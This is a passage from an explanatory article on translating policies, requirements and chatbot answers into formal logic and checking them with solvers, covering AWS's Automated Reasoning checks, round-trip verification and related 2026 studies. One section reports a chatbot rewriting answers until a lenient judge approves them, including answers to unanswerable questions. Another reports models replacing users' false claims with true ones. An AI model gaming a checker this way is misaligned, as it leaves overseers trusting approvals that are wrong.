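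These results also come from old models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The same method reached 93.9 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 95.7 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. No study in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors than the studies report. But *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested five newer models, most of them small, and found that natural English was still harder to translate than artificial puzzles. When the models translated a whole problem and Prover9 solved it, they averaged 97.2 per cent on the artificial puzzles of ProofWriter but only 77.5 per cent on the natural English of FOLIO.

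Canoğlu and Qara raised the FOLIO figure to 88.4 per cent by having the model write a proof in English and checking each step separately, so that one bad formula no longer spoiled the whole proof. Prover9 changed an answer only when the model was uncertain, so much of the 88.4 per cent still reflects the model's own judgement.

### When the user leaves something unsaid

Suppose a shop gives members free delivery, and a customer writes, "I joined last year. Is my delivery free?" A literal translation gives Joined(customer, lastYear) and ∀x (Member(x) → FreeDelivery(x)). Nothing connects joining with being a member, so the solver can't determine the answer. If the model adds the rule that everyone who joined is a member, the solver proves that delivery is free, even though the customer may have cancelled since joining.

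The customer sees only the answer in either case. "Yes" may depend on a rule the shop never stated, and "can't tell" may mean that the policy doesn't cover the question or that the translation left out something obvious. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a definite answer deserves more trust than an uncertain one, at least when the model translates and proves in a single pass on tidy problems. Wang and colleagues' figures for contracts are less reassuring, because the models invented assumptions there.

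An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise, which a language model can supply. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) used DeepSeek v3.2 to write one to three steps linking a premise to a claim before a program translated them into logic. For comparison, it used the same method to produce premises that left the claim unsupported or contradicted it. The choice of premises therefore largely determines whether the logic supports the claim.

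Wang and colleagues propose letting a person make that choice. The solver would start from what the text establishes and find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result from "neutral" to "entailed" or "contradicted". A lawyer would then accept or reject only those assumptions. In the shop example, the system would ask the customer, "Are you still a member?"

More capable models should find such questions more reliably, but they will sometimes still have to ask them. The two people who labelled the contracts were trained in formal reasoning and had a written guide, but they still disagreed on 19 per cent of the examples, mostly over whether the passage contained enough information to support the statement.

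## Checking chatbot answers against company policies

A company that offers its customers a chatbot can settle in advance much of what a contract or a story leaves unsaid, because its rules are usually in writing, they apply to every customer, and someone on the staff knows what they mean. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a product based on this idea called Automated Reasoning checks, which has been available since August 2025 as part of a set of chatbot safeguards. After the chatbot writes an answer, language models translate it into formulas, and a solver tests these against a formal version of the company's rules.

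An, Bayless and colleagues describe and test the design in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. All but one of them work at Amazon.

### From the document to the rules

Their main example is the admission policy of a park:

- Regular admission costs $50, and admission in the low season costs 75 per cent of that.
- Seniors, meaning people older than 65, get a 40 per cent discount. Anyone who gets a discount also pays a $10 processing fee.
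- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission with credits. A credit counts as a dollar but costs 60 cents, and credits come in packs of five. Visitors who use credits get a discount of at most 25 per cent.
- A 10 per cent tax applies to the final expense.

A component called the Policy Model Creator turns such a document into variables and rules. A language model goes through the text piece by piece. For each statement it can formalize, it writes variables and the rules that connect them, and gives each variable a type and an English description. For the park, isLowSeason is true or false, and feeAfterDiscount is a number that represents the fee after discounts but before tax. One rule is isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee. Another, 2 × customerCredits ≤ feeAfterDiscount, limits credits to half of the discounted fee.

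A program then compares the descriptions of variables from different pieces of the text and merges the variables that seem to mean the same thing, which reduces the risk of split predicates. The software produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

The rules contain no quantifiers. Every variable describes the case at hand, such as this visitor on this day. An and colleagues chose this simpler logic because people write policies for other people to read, and these rarely need complex quantification. Leaving out quantifiers prevents scope errors, such as translating "every Swede has a mother" to mean that all Swedes have the same mother. But a rule about pairs of people, such as a ban on approving a relative's expenses, must be reduced to a single variable such as approverIsRelative.

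When the system later translates a chatbot's answer, it can use only these variables. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, their descriptions are the most important factor in accurate translation. Suppose an employee writes, "I've been working here for 2 years", and the policy has a variable tenureMonths. If the description is only "How long the employee has worked", the model may fail to write 24. A better description includes an instruction to convert years into months. Someone still has to do the knowledge engineer's job, but can now do part of it in English.

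The company's staff can then check the rules by reading them in plain English, which the software produces from fixed templates because a language model might introduce new errors. They can also look up which sentences in the document support each rule. To test the rules, they can write questions with the results they expect, or have a solver generate situations that the rules allow and then mark the ones that should be impossible. Since June 2026, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the software can also work out changes that make the rules pass the tests. This saves effort, but rules that pass every test may still be wrong about a question the tests don't cover.

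### A senior with $35.40

Suppose a senior who has $35.40 to spend plans a trip in the low season and asks the chatbot, "Can I visit the park?" The chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough. A component called the Answer Verifier translates this exchange into premises, which describe the customer's situation, and a conclusion, which is what the chatbot asserted:

- Premises: ageClass = SENIOR ∧ isLowSeason ∧ totalAdmissionFund = 35.4
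- Conclusion: ¬isEntryAllowed

The solver looks for situations that fit both the park's rules and the premises. Whether the visitor can afford to enter depends on the credits:

| Step | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $50 × 0.75 = $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $37.50 × 0.60 = $22.50 | $37.50 × 0.75 = $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
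| What the visitor spends | $32.50 in cash | $9 on credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| With 10 per cent tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. With 15 credits, the visitor can enter and has about 6 cents left. The credits cost $9 and pay for $15 of admission, a saving of $6, but using them reduces the discount by $5.625. No other number of credits works. Ten bring the total to $37.54, which is still too much, and twenty would cover more than half of the fee.

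The solver therefore finds one situation where the conclusion is true and another where it is false. The chatbot's answer neither follows from the rules and premises nor contradicts them, so the result is "satisfiable" rather than "valid". The system returns both situations, and comparing them shows that the answer overlooked credits.

An and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to check the answer, and both called it valid. Both considered credits but dismissed them because the discount would be smaller, without calculating the total. This test covered one puzzle and two models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about what current models would do.

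The system can return seven results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and the premises. |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts them. |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false. |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules. |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree. |
| No translations | The text doesn't fit the policy's variables. |
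| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long. |

Only "valid" amounts to an approval. The system tests for "impossible" before "valid", because contradictory premises would otherwise let any answer through.

"Satisfiable" is a safe result for the park visitor, but arguably the wrong one. In ordinary English, "Can I visit the park?" asks whether there is some way to get in. There is, so the answer "no" is wrong. A formula for that question would need ∃, to express that some number of credits is enough to enter. The system's logic has no ∃, so the translation leaves the number of credits open, and the answer "yes" would also come out as satisfiable.

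The result also depends on how one reads the tax rule. An and colleagues take "final expense" to mean what the visitor spends, which is $32.125 with credits. If it meant the admission fee of $38.125, the tax would be $3.81 and the total $35.94, so credits would not help and the chatbot's "no" would be valid. The system's published output is also inconsistent about tax. Its value for finalAdmissionFee is before tax with credits ($38.125) but after tax without them ($35.75).

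### Three translations and a confidence score

The solver's result is right if the translation and the rules are right, but the translation can be wrong. To catch translation errors, the system has three language models translate the exchange separately, and a solver checks whether the resulting formulas are logically equivalent, since equivalent formulas can look different.

The confidence score for a pair of premises P and conclusion C is the share of the translations from which P → C follows. A translation that contradicts P doesn't count, because P → C is true whenever P is false. If all three models translate the park exchange in the same way, the score is 1. If one of them writes isEntryAllowed where the others write ¬isEntryAllowed, the system returns two pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. By default, the system requires a score of 1. If the score is lower, it returns "translation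 ambiguous" with two of the competing translations and a situation in which they differ. The customer can lower the threshold.

LINC also translated each problem several times, but it took a vote on the solver's answers. Different formulas can lead to the same answer, so comparing the formulas themselves is a stricter test.

Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that confidence in a translation grows as a theorem prover shows more attempts to be equivalent. That holds only if the attempts don't share a mistake. Three models could all translate "final expense" in a way the park did not intend, and the score would still be 1.

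Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, provide some evidence on whether agreement between translations indicates that they are correct. They had a small model that they had trained for the task translate FOLIO problems ten times each, and grouped the translations that were logically equivalent. A translation from the largest group matched the reference formula 25.9 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 24.1 per cent for one picked at random from the ten. This is a harsher test than Amazon's system faces, because one small model probably repeats its own mistakes more often than three different models make the same one, and FOLIO's reference formulas contain errors. Hou and colleagues also found that a larger model's translations were better training material when they mostly agreed with each other than when they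 didn't, so agreement does carry some information.

Hou and colleagues also aimed for speed. An and colleagues report that a check with three translations takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is a long time to wait for a chatbot. The small model that Hou and colleagues trained typically responded in about 4 seconds, compared with about 17 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Results can also vary between runs. The consultancy tecRacer tested the product with a fictional company that insures people against mythical creatures and covers at most 50 zombies per incident (*The cure?*, 2025). When a customer planned to "hold" 51 zombies and the chatbot answered that basic insurance didn't cover this, the result was "valid". In another run, with "hold" mistyped as "held", the result was "translation ambiguous". The typo may have caused the change, or the models may have translated differently the second time.

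In another of tecRacer's tests, a customer kept 5 vampires and 10 zombies together, and the chatbot answered that a basic policy covered them. The check returned "satisfiable", which is not an approval, but the answer broke two company rules. Vampires and zombies cannot share a coverage area, and coverage is limited to four vampires per household. The extracted rules probably did not connect these limits to whether a policy covers the customer.

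### What 99.4 per cent means

An and colleagues tested the system on an extended version of ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They made faulty answers from correct ones by removing a condition, reversing the answer or merging conditions that contradict each other. Adding 14 questions that the documents do not answer brought the total to 563 cases, of which 377 had a correct answer. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions, using the rules exactly as the software had extracted them.

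They compared the system with LINC and with language models acting as judges, which read the document, the question and the answer and choose a verdict. The table gives the published figures for soundness and recall, and its last column is calculated from the counts.

| Method | Soundness | Recall | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
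| Automated Reasoning checks, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Language-model judges, three of three agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |
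| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |

Recall is the share of correct answers that a method approved. Soundness here is one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions:

1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 0.994

In logic, a sound method never proves anything that doesn't follow from its premises. The soundness score used here is different, because a system can raise it by approving fewer answers. A system that approved nothing would score 100 per cent, while one that approved everything would still score 67 per cent, because two thirds of the answers were correct.

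An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards refusals, so they also report recall. They chose the measure because a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely each one is to end in a wrong approval. A customer who has received an approved answer cares instead about how often approved answers are wrong. In this test, 10 of 179 were, or about one in 18. The judge with extended thinking did only slightly worse by this standard, and it approved nearly four times as many correct answers.

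LINC made only one wrong approval, but it failed to produce a verdict on 696 of the 1,689 decisions. Those failures count as refusals, so they lowered its recall but not its soundness.

The reliability of an approval also depends on how often the chatbot answers correctly. A third of the answers in the benchmark were faulty. If a chatbot were correct 90 per cent of the time and the system made errors at the same rates as in the test, only about 1.3 per cent of the system's approvals would be wrong.

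Requiring all three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct ones from 317 to 169. The system lost nearly nine correct approvals for each wrong one it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. An and colleagues are concerned with cases such as a chatbot wrongly telling a customer that they qualify for a loan at 0 per cent interest.

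These figures fit poorly with Amazon's advertising. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the benchmark, the system approved about 15 per cent of the correct responses, and 42.4 per cent of all its decisions were right. Only its soundness was near 99 per cent, and AWS doesn't explain in the announcement what the advertised figure measures.

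Some of the system's caution seems to come from the rules rather than the solver. An and colleagues ran a test without the solver in which they gave the language-model judges the extracted rules instead of the document. Wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, and recall fell from 29.0 to 24.7 per cent.

### Rewriting an answer until it passes

After a refusal, the chatbot can use the solver's findings to rewrite its answer. In the park example, it could reply that $35.40 is not enough unless the visitor buys credits, which does follow from the rules. An and colleagues tried this with six businesses' policies, which people had corrected beforehand. The share of valid answers rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds of rewriting. Rewriting worked well when the original result was "satisfiable" but badly when it was "translation ambiguous", because a better answer can't make up for missing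 or overlapping variables.

Repeated rewriting is risky if the checker is lenient, because the chatbot may find wording that passes the check without being correct. On the ConditionalQA cases, a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge approved 42.0 per cent of the answers at first and 94.6 per cent after one rewrite. After ten rounds, it had approved answers to all 14 questions that the documents do not answer. A panel of three judges had approved answers to nine of these questions, and Automated Reasoning checks had approved an answer to one. This is stronger evidence for the solver than the soundness figures, although 14 questions is a small number.

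### An airline's refund policy

The benchmark used uncorrected rules, which An and colleagues do not recommend for serious use. To measure the effect of correction, they compared the rules the software had extracted from the airline Ryanair's refund policy with a version that people had revised. The test had 62 statements and answers, of which 44 were correct. Some came word for word from the policy, a language model wrote others, and three people wrote the rest.

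| | Soundness | Recall | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted rules | 96.8% | 25.0% | 11 | 2 |
| After human revision | 100% | 45.5% | 20 | 0 |

The revision took several person-hours, much of them spent on questions the policy leaves open. For example, passengers can get a refund after a death that occurs before the day of travel, but it is unclear what happens if the death occurs on that day. Passengers may also get a refund if their departure is at least five hours late, but the policy does not specify whether those who waited and then flew still qualify. A better translator could not have settled these questions from the text, because the answers depend on what the airline wants its policy to be.

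Other problems came from rules with exceptions. Near the start, the document states that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Special circumstances that override this appear later. The software had turned the two passages into separate rules:

- didFlightOperate ∧ ¬didPassengerTravel → ¬isRefundEligible
- flightDisruptionReason = DENIED_BOARDING → isRefundEligible

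If an airline refuses to let a passenger board and the flight then leaves, the passenger meets both conditions. The rules make that passenger both eligible and not eligible, so according to the formulas no such passenger can exist. When a test answer stated that such a passenger could get a refund, the system returned "impossible" and listed the two rules. The answer was right, but the first rule was wrong because its conditions should have included the exceptions. The example of birds and penguins has the same problem, but here the solver located the faulty rule.

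The improvement is real but hard to measure precisely. The people who revised the rules had already seen about two-thirds of the test items, which may have guided their changes. The system approved none of the 18 incorrect answers, but with so few, its true rate of approving incorrect answers could be as high as about 15 per cent. Even after the revision, the system failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers.

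In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook lists getting people to agree on rules among the field's biggest challenges, alongside accurate translation. He says complex rules often contain contradictions that people notice only when they try to agree on an interpretation, as happened at Amazon when staff tried to work out exactly what AWS's own access policies meant. Even a formal version that an airline's lawyers accept records only the airline's interpretation, and a court could read the same sentence differently.

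### What an approval covers

An and colleagues note that tables of numbers, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalize without human help, and that unclear pronouns and unstated time limits can lead to wrong formulas. Revising the rules for a large document takes significant effort, although a company can then reuse them for every later question. They also acknowledge that the faulty answers they created through mechanical changes may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make in practice.

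According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service works only in English and doesn't block anything itself, so the customer's own software has to decide what to do with a result.

"Valid" also applies only to the parts of an answer that the system managed to translate. AWS gives the example of a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the school's policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, the result may be "valid". The system will probably list "fake" among the parts it didn't translate, so the school's software has to check that list. A false statement that fits the variables won't appear there. If the park visitor is really 60, the premise ageClass = SENIOR still accurately translates what the visitor wrote, and the solver will work out the senior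 price.

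## Methods for catching a wrong translation

A program can compare two formulas, but it can't compare a formula with what somebody meant, because the meaning exists only in the person's words and head, and the words often fit more than one formula. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a language model for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping any number that occurred twice. Both results fit the request, and running the programs doesn't show which one the user meant. Lahiri concludes that only the user can confirm that a formal statement is correct.

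Most users can't read formulas, though, and a company may have thousands of rules. Researchers have therefore looked for automated comparisons that tend to fail when a translation is wrong.

### Translating there and back

One such comparison is round-trip checking, which works as follows:

1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, the model receives only the formula and describes it in English.
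3. In another call, it receives only that description and translates it into a formula again.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. Every call used the same list of predicates so that two formulas wouldn't fail the test merely because they used different names.

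When a rule fails, a model looks for the step that went wrong. It compares the rule with the first formula, then that formula with the English description, then the description with the last formula, and stops at the first mismatch. The system redoes the faulty step, with the mismatch explained in the prompt, and then all later steps. It tries this up to three times. The table gives the share of rules that passed. "Start again" means that the system repeated the whole process without a diagnosis.

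| Rules and model | No repair | Start again | Repair, own diagnosis | Repair, Claude's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | (same) |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

Repair worked best when Claude made the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first step in 83 per cent of its traffic diagnoses and 97 per cent of its wildlife diagnoses. The instruction to check the steps in order caused most of this. Without it, GPT-5.2 chose the first step far less often. Some rules stayed wrong after every kind of repair. Several of these suspend a duty under some condition, but the English description turned the suspension into a positive statement, so the final formula had the opposite meaning.

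These percentages measure agreement between two formulas, which can agree even when both are wrong. Suppose a model translates "Seniors get a discount" as ∀x Discount(x). If it accurately describes that formula as "Everybody gets a discount" and accurately translates the description back to ∀x Discount(x), the rule passes. The rule also passes if the model takes "senior" to mean a final-year student and writes a predicate that clearly has that meaning. The solver compares only the two formulas, not the original rule, so a mistake in the first formula goes undetected if the model describes the formula accurately and translates the description accurately. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error.

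Passing is still some evidence that a translation is correct, probably because a rule that is hard to translate often goes wrong at several steps. As a separate check, a small neural network compared each original rule with its English description. After repairs based on the model's own diagnosis, the network classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for 57 of the 378 rules that passed (15 per cent) and 23 of the 75 that failed (31 per cent).

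But repair improved faithfulness much less than agreement. In the published counts, totaled across both models and both sets of rules, the number of passing rules rose from 258 to 378 out of 453, while the number with an unrelated or contradictory description fell only from 86 to 80. These counts are rough because the small network makes mistakes, especially with legal text. A simple explanation for the difference is that Claude blamed the last step in more than half of its diagnoses, and redoing that step doesn't change the first formula. Such a repair can remove a false alarm, but it can't correct the formula that the user will rely on.

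A small human check also suggests that many failures were false alarms. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed the round trip. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that failed. The other four had minor faults. A failed round trip is a reason to look at a formula, but not strong evidence that it is wrong.

### When one sentence produces several formulas

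Another way to find doubtful translations is to translate the same sentence several times and see whether the results differ, as Amazon's system does with three models. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used such differences to find ambiguous sentences in the safety requirements for a dialysis machine. One requirement gives a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C. Some formulas included both end points, some excluded both, and some excluded 33 but included 40. The solver returned temperatures on which the formulas differed, such as exactly 33 °C.

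For 12 of 64 requirements, the translated formulas weren't equivalent. A language model then rewrote each of the 12 until repeated translations agreed, and the system showed the user the new text for review. The agreement shows only that the new wording is clear. If the model decided that 33 °C is acceptable, every later translation will include it, even if the engineers intended otherwise. The solver had already found the question to ask the engineers, but a reviewer who sees only the rewritten requirement may not notice that the model made a choice.

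A round-trip test would probably miss this problem, since a formula that includes 33 °C has a clear description that translates back into the same formula. All 64 requirements passed a round-trip test, but the system is designed to clarify ambiguous requirements first, which would have made passing easier.

### Ordering candidate formulas by strength

When several formulas disagree, Acar and Goldweber (2026) argue in *Safe Autoformalization* that the choice should depend on what the formula is for, rather than on which one is most common. A company that enforces a security policy needs a formula at least as strong as the policy, or violations will get through. A customer who relies on the policy needs one that is no stronger, or they will assume protections that nobody promised.

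Their example is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A language model might produce these candidates:

| Candidate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Certificate and token | Every request uses a connection on which both sides show a certificate, and carries a signed token that permits payments. |
| Certificate and address | Every request uses such a connection and comes from an approved network address. |
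| Certificate | Every request uses such a connection. |
| Credential | Every request carries some valid credential, such as a key, token or certificate. |
| Credential on arrival | Every request that actually arrives carries a valid credential. |

A solver orders the candidates by strength, producing an entailment graph in which each arrow points from a stronger formula to a weaker one. Both two-part candidates entail "certificate", which entails "credential", which entails "credential on arrival". Neither two-part candidate entails the other.

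Suppose the service runs on a trusted internal network and has no outside regulations to meet. To find a formula to enforce, the program starts from the strongest candidates and tries to weaken them. Before moving from a formula u to a weaker formula v, it works out the extra situations that v allows, those where v ∧ ¬u is true. For example, moving from "certificate and token" to "certificate" would also allow requests that have a certificate but no token. A language model reads the policy and the background information and judges whether the extra situations still satisfy the policy. In a trusted network they do, so the program moves to "certificate" and then, for a similar reason, to "credential".

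The model needs to judge only the extra situations, because anything else that satisfies v also satisfies u, which the program has already accepted.

The last move, to "credential on arrival", would allow a service that checks no credentials but has not yet received a request. The model rules out this move, so "credential" is the weakest candidate that guarantees the policy.

To find a formula to rely on, the program starts from the weakest candidate and tries to strengthen it. Here the weakest candidate is that requests carry credentials when they arrive, which the policy surely guarantees. Moving from a candidate v to a stronger candidate u requires the policy to guarantee v → u, which is what u adds to v. In this case, the policy would have to guarantee that the service must check credentials even if nobody ever sends a request. The model rejects the move because "all requests" might mean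 only those that occur, so "credential on arrival" is the strongest candidate that the policy guarantees.

The program can express the difference between the two results as a formula in which "credential on arrival" is true and "credential" is false. The formula describes, for example, a new service that checks nothing and that nobody has connected to the network. The sentence leaves open whether such a service breaks the policy.

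Background information can close the gap. Suppose instead that the service handles card payments on an open network, and industry rules require proof of authorization for each payment. No list of approved addresses can cover every legitimate customer, so the solver rules out "certificate and address". Both searches then end at "certificate and token", which leaves no question open.

In a third setting, regulations require two independent layers of authentication. Either two-part candidate then guarantees the policy, and the upward search ends at "certificate". Acar and Goldweber conclude that the remaining question is whether some other second layer would also count. But the step up to "certificate" is doubtful, because a signed token and a list of approved addresses would also be two layers, so a customer who assumed that every connection used certificates could be wrong.

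The guarantee depends on such judgments. Acar and Goldweber give Lean-checked proofs that the formulas are safe if the language model never accepts a move it should reject. Wrongly rejecting a move does less harm, since it leaves the company with a stricter rule than it needs or the customer with a weaker assumption. A poor set of candidates has the same effect. The proofs cover the search but can't show that the model's judgments are right.

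### How often the chosen formula was safe

Acar and Goldweber, working at Amazon Web Services, tested the method on 64 safety rules for setting up cloud services. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidate formulas and also judged the moves between them. All the candidates were equivalent for 44 rules, so only 20 rules required a choice. An expert determined the right formula for each of these, partly by deploying configurations that obeyed or broke the rule. The table compares the methods on the 20 rules.

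| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Stricter but safe | Unsafe | Rejected every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Most common formula | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model chooses the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The competing methods in the second and third rows were unsafe in 25 and 10 per cent of cases. The last row is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same model without the graph. The model made many more errors when asked whether a whole formula guarantees a sentence than when asked about the difference between two formulas.

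One of the 20 rules required logging for all "methods", the operations that a web service offers. Four of ten candidate formulas required logging for every method but allowed a service to have no methods. Another three also required at least one method. The first reading is the usual one in logic, where a statement about all methods is true if there are none. But Amazon treats a service with no logging configured as a violation, so the most common formula was unsafe. The entailment graph led to the stricter one.

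With only twenty cases, the true rate of unsafe choices could be as high as about 14 per cent. The scores also leave out the 44 rules whose candidates were all equivalent, even though equivalent candidates can share a mistake.

A larger test used 152 statements, made up of some of the original rules and altered versions of them. A language model flagged suspicious choices, and the researchers inspected only those by hand. They confirmed three unsafe choices that came from wrong judgments, but there may be more among the choices they didn't inspect. Two concerned the same rule, which requires a setting to be "ENABLED". The chosen formulas also accepted "enabled" in lower case, which doesn't turn encryption on. The third concerned a rule with the note "(Node.js and Python only)" after a requirement about code typed directly into a configuration. The model took the note to mean that the requirement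 didn't apply to other programming languages, but Amazon doesn't allow such code in other languages at all.

For ten more statements, no candidate was strong enough, but the program returned one anyway because it had started from the strongest candidates without checking that they guaranteed the statement. Acar and Goldweber count these as cases in which the program should have declined to answer, so they report that at least 98.0 per cent of its choices were safe. A company using the program unchanged would have received at least 13 unsafe formulas out of 152, or about 9 per cent. The missing check seems easy to add but may be unreliable, because the model would have to judge a whole formula, a kind of question it answered badly in the smaller test.

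### Running candidates on concrete cases

If a formula describes what a program should do, one can run the program and see whether the formula comes out true. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a system called Monty that does this for Java. One of their examples concerns a method that inserts an element into a list at a given position. The sentence to translate says that if the position is valid, the inserted element will be there afterwards. Monty handles it as follows:

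1. A language model writes five candidate formulas.
2. The system discards any that Java can't compile, such as one with a surplus bracket.
3. A testing program creates many lists, inserts elements into them and records whether each candidate is true every time. This is called fuzz testing.
4. A language model describes each candidate in English and compares the description with the original sentence, clause by clause. It gives a score from −1 to 1, and the system discards candidates whose average over several attempts is below 0.6.
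5. From the rest, the system keeps the best-scoring candidate that passed every test and the best-scoring one that failed.
6. If both exist, it looks for a case on which they differ and asks the user which result is right.

Step 4, which translates candidates back into English, caught one that covered only positions below the length of the list and so left out insertion at the end. Step 3, which runs the code, caught one that crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no value". That candidate had a perfect score in step 4 because its English description didn't reveal the problem.

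A formula that fails its tests may still be worth keeping, because the mistake may be in the program, and programmers often write such formulas to find mistakes in programs. Suppose the sentence says that a result is positive, and the program sometimes returns zero. The formula x > 0 fails and x ≥ 0 passes. A system that kept only x ≥ 0 would treat "positive" as including zero, and would hide the bug if the user meant to exclude zero. The right choice depends on what the user meant, so Monty asks the user about the case of zero. Learning from a few well-chosen questions is called active learning.

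The test used 416 sentences that a language model had written to describe correct formulas. The first answer from Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, matched the reference formula 75.0 per cent of the time. When Monty used the same model, 91.6 per cent of the formulas it returned matched. Most of the gain came from Monty returning nothing in doubtful cases, since the number of correct formulas rose only from 312 to 315. The gain was smaller with stronger models. On a subset of 96 sentences, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 90.6 to 92.6 per cent.

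Liu and colleagues also tested 66 sentences that made false claims about a program. Only 61.3 per cent of the formulas that Monty returned with GPT-OSS matched the reference, and 22.7 per cent with Qwen. The models tended to write a true statement about the program instead of translating the false one. If all five candidates silently correct the user's claim, testing can't recover the original.

The score from step 4 is also a weak guide. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.66 at ranking right formulas above wrong ones. Just asking whether a formula's English description was equivalent to the sentence reached 0.61.

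Fuzz testing requires a program that can be run. A non-disclosure agreement has none, and neither does a shop's discount rule until somebody writes software for it. Testers can still invent cases for such rules, but a person has to decide the correct result for each.

### When to ask the user

People are often better at judging cases than formulas. In TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, the model writes several programs for a user's request and looks for inputs on which they differ. Someone who asks for the elements that two lists share might have to say whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the answer is no, the system discards the programs that keep repeated numbers. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40 per cent of AI-written programs without this help and 84 per cent with it. The tasks were small, and developers are used to reading such examples.

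Monty's questions were tested less realistically, because a program that knew the reference formula played the user. There were also few occasions to ask, since with either model only nine of the 416 sentences left two candidates, at least one of them right. With Qwen, the procedure still ended with a wrong formula in two of those nine.

A clarifying question is useful only if the remaining candidate translations differ in a situation that can occur. No question is needed for the card-payment service, because its circumstances leave only one reading. The internal service has two readings, but the company can enforce credentials on every request while its customers assume only that arriving requests carry them. Both the company and its customers are then safe whichever reading is right, so the question can wait.

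This solution suits security rules because a stricter rule usually does limited harm. But Acar and Goldweber note that a formula combining the requirements of every candidate would have passed their automatic check on all 152 statements, though it might reject many acceptable configurations. For the shop's discount, the strictest formula would require a customer to be a "senior" in both senses, which almost nobody is, so the program has to ask which sense is meant.

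A model can ask which meaning is intended only if its candidate translations include both. It could look for missing readings by translating the sentence for several settings, such as a university bookshop and a pharmacy. Acar and Goldweber did something similar for the payment service. They had the model write formulas for different kinds of network and got a wider range of candidates.

The question also has to go to someone who can answer it. A customer can tell a chatbot how old they are, but only the shop knows whether its discount was meant for students.

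## Mathematics and software: symbols that already have definitions

Mathematicians rarely have to ask what a word in a theorem means, because they have agreed on definitions. Mathlib, the main community library for the proof assistant Lean, formalizes many thousands of these definitions. A language model can translate "K is compact" as IsCompact K, which Mathlib defines. In the Olympic medals story, by contrast, GPT-5 had to make up its own predicates, and it then couldn't connect the premise with the conclusion.

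Mathematics also avoids the problem of the Chinese dictionary, because each Mathlib definition leads to simpler ones until the chain ends in the basic rules built into Lean. Coelho Mollo and Millière allowed that the meaning of a logical word such as "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it permits. If so, symbols built up from logic need no connection to a camera or body to have meaning. Mathematicians can use these symbols without settling whether they mean anything to Lean, as long as they check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind.

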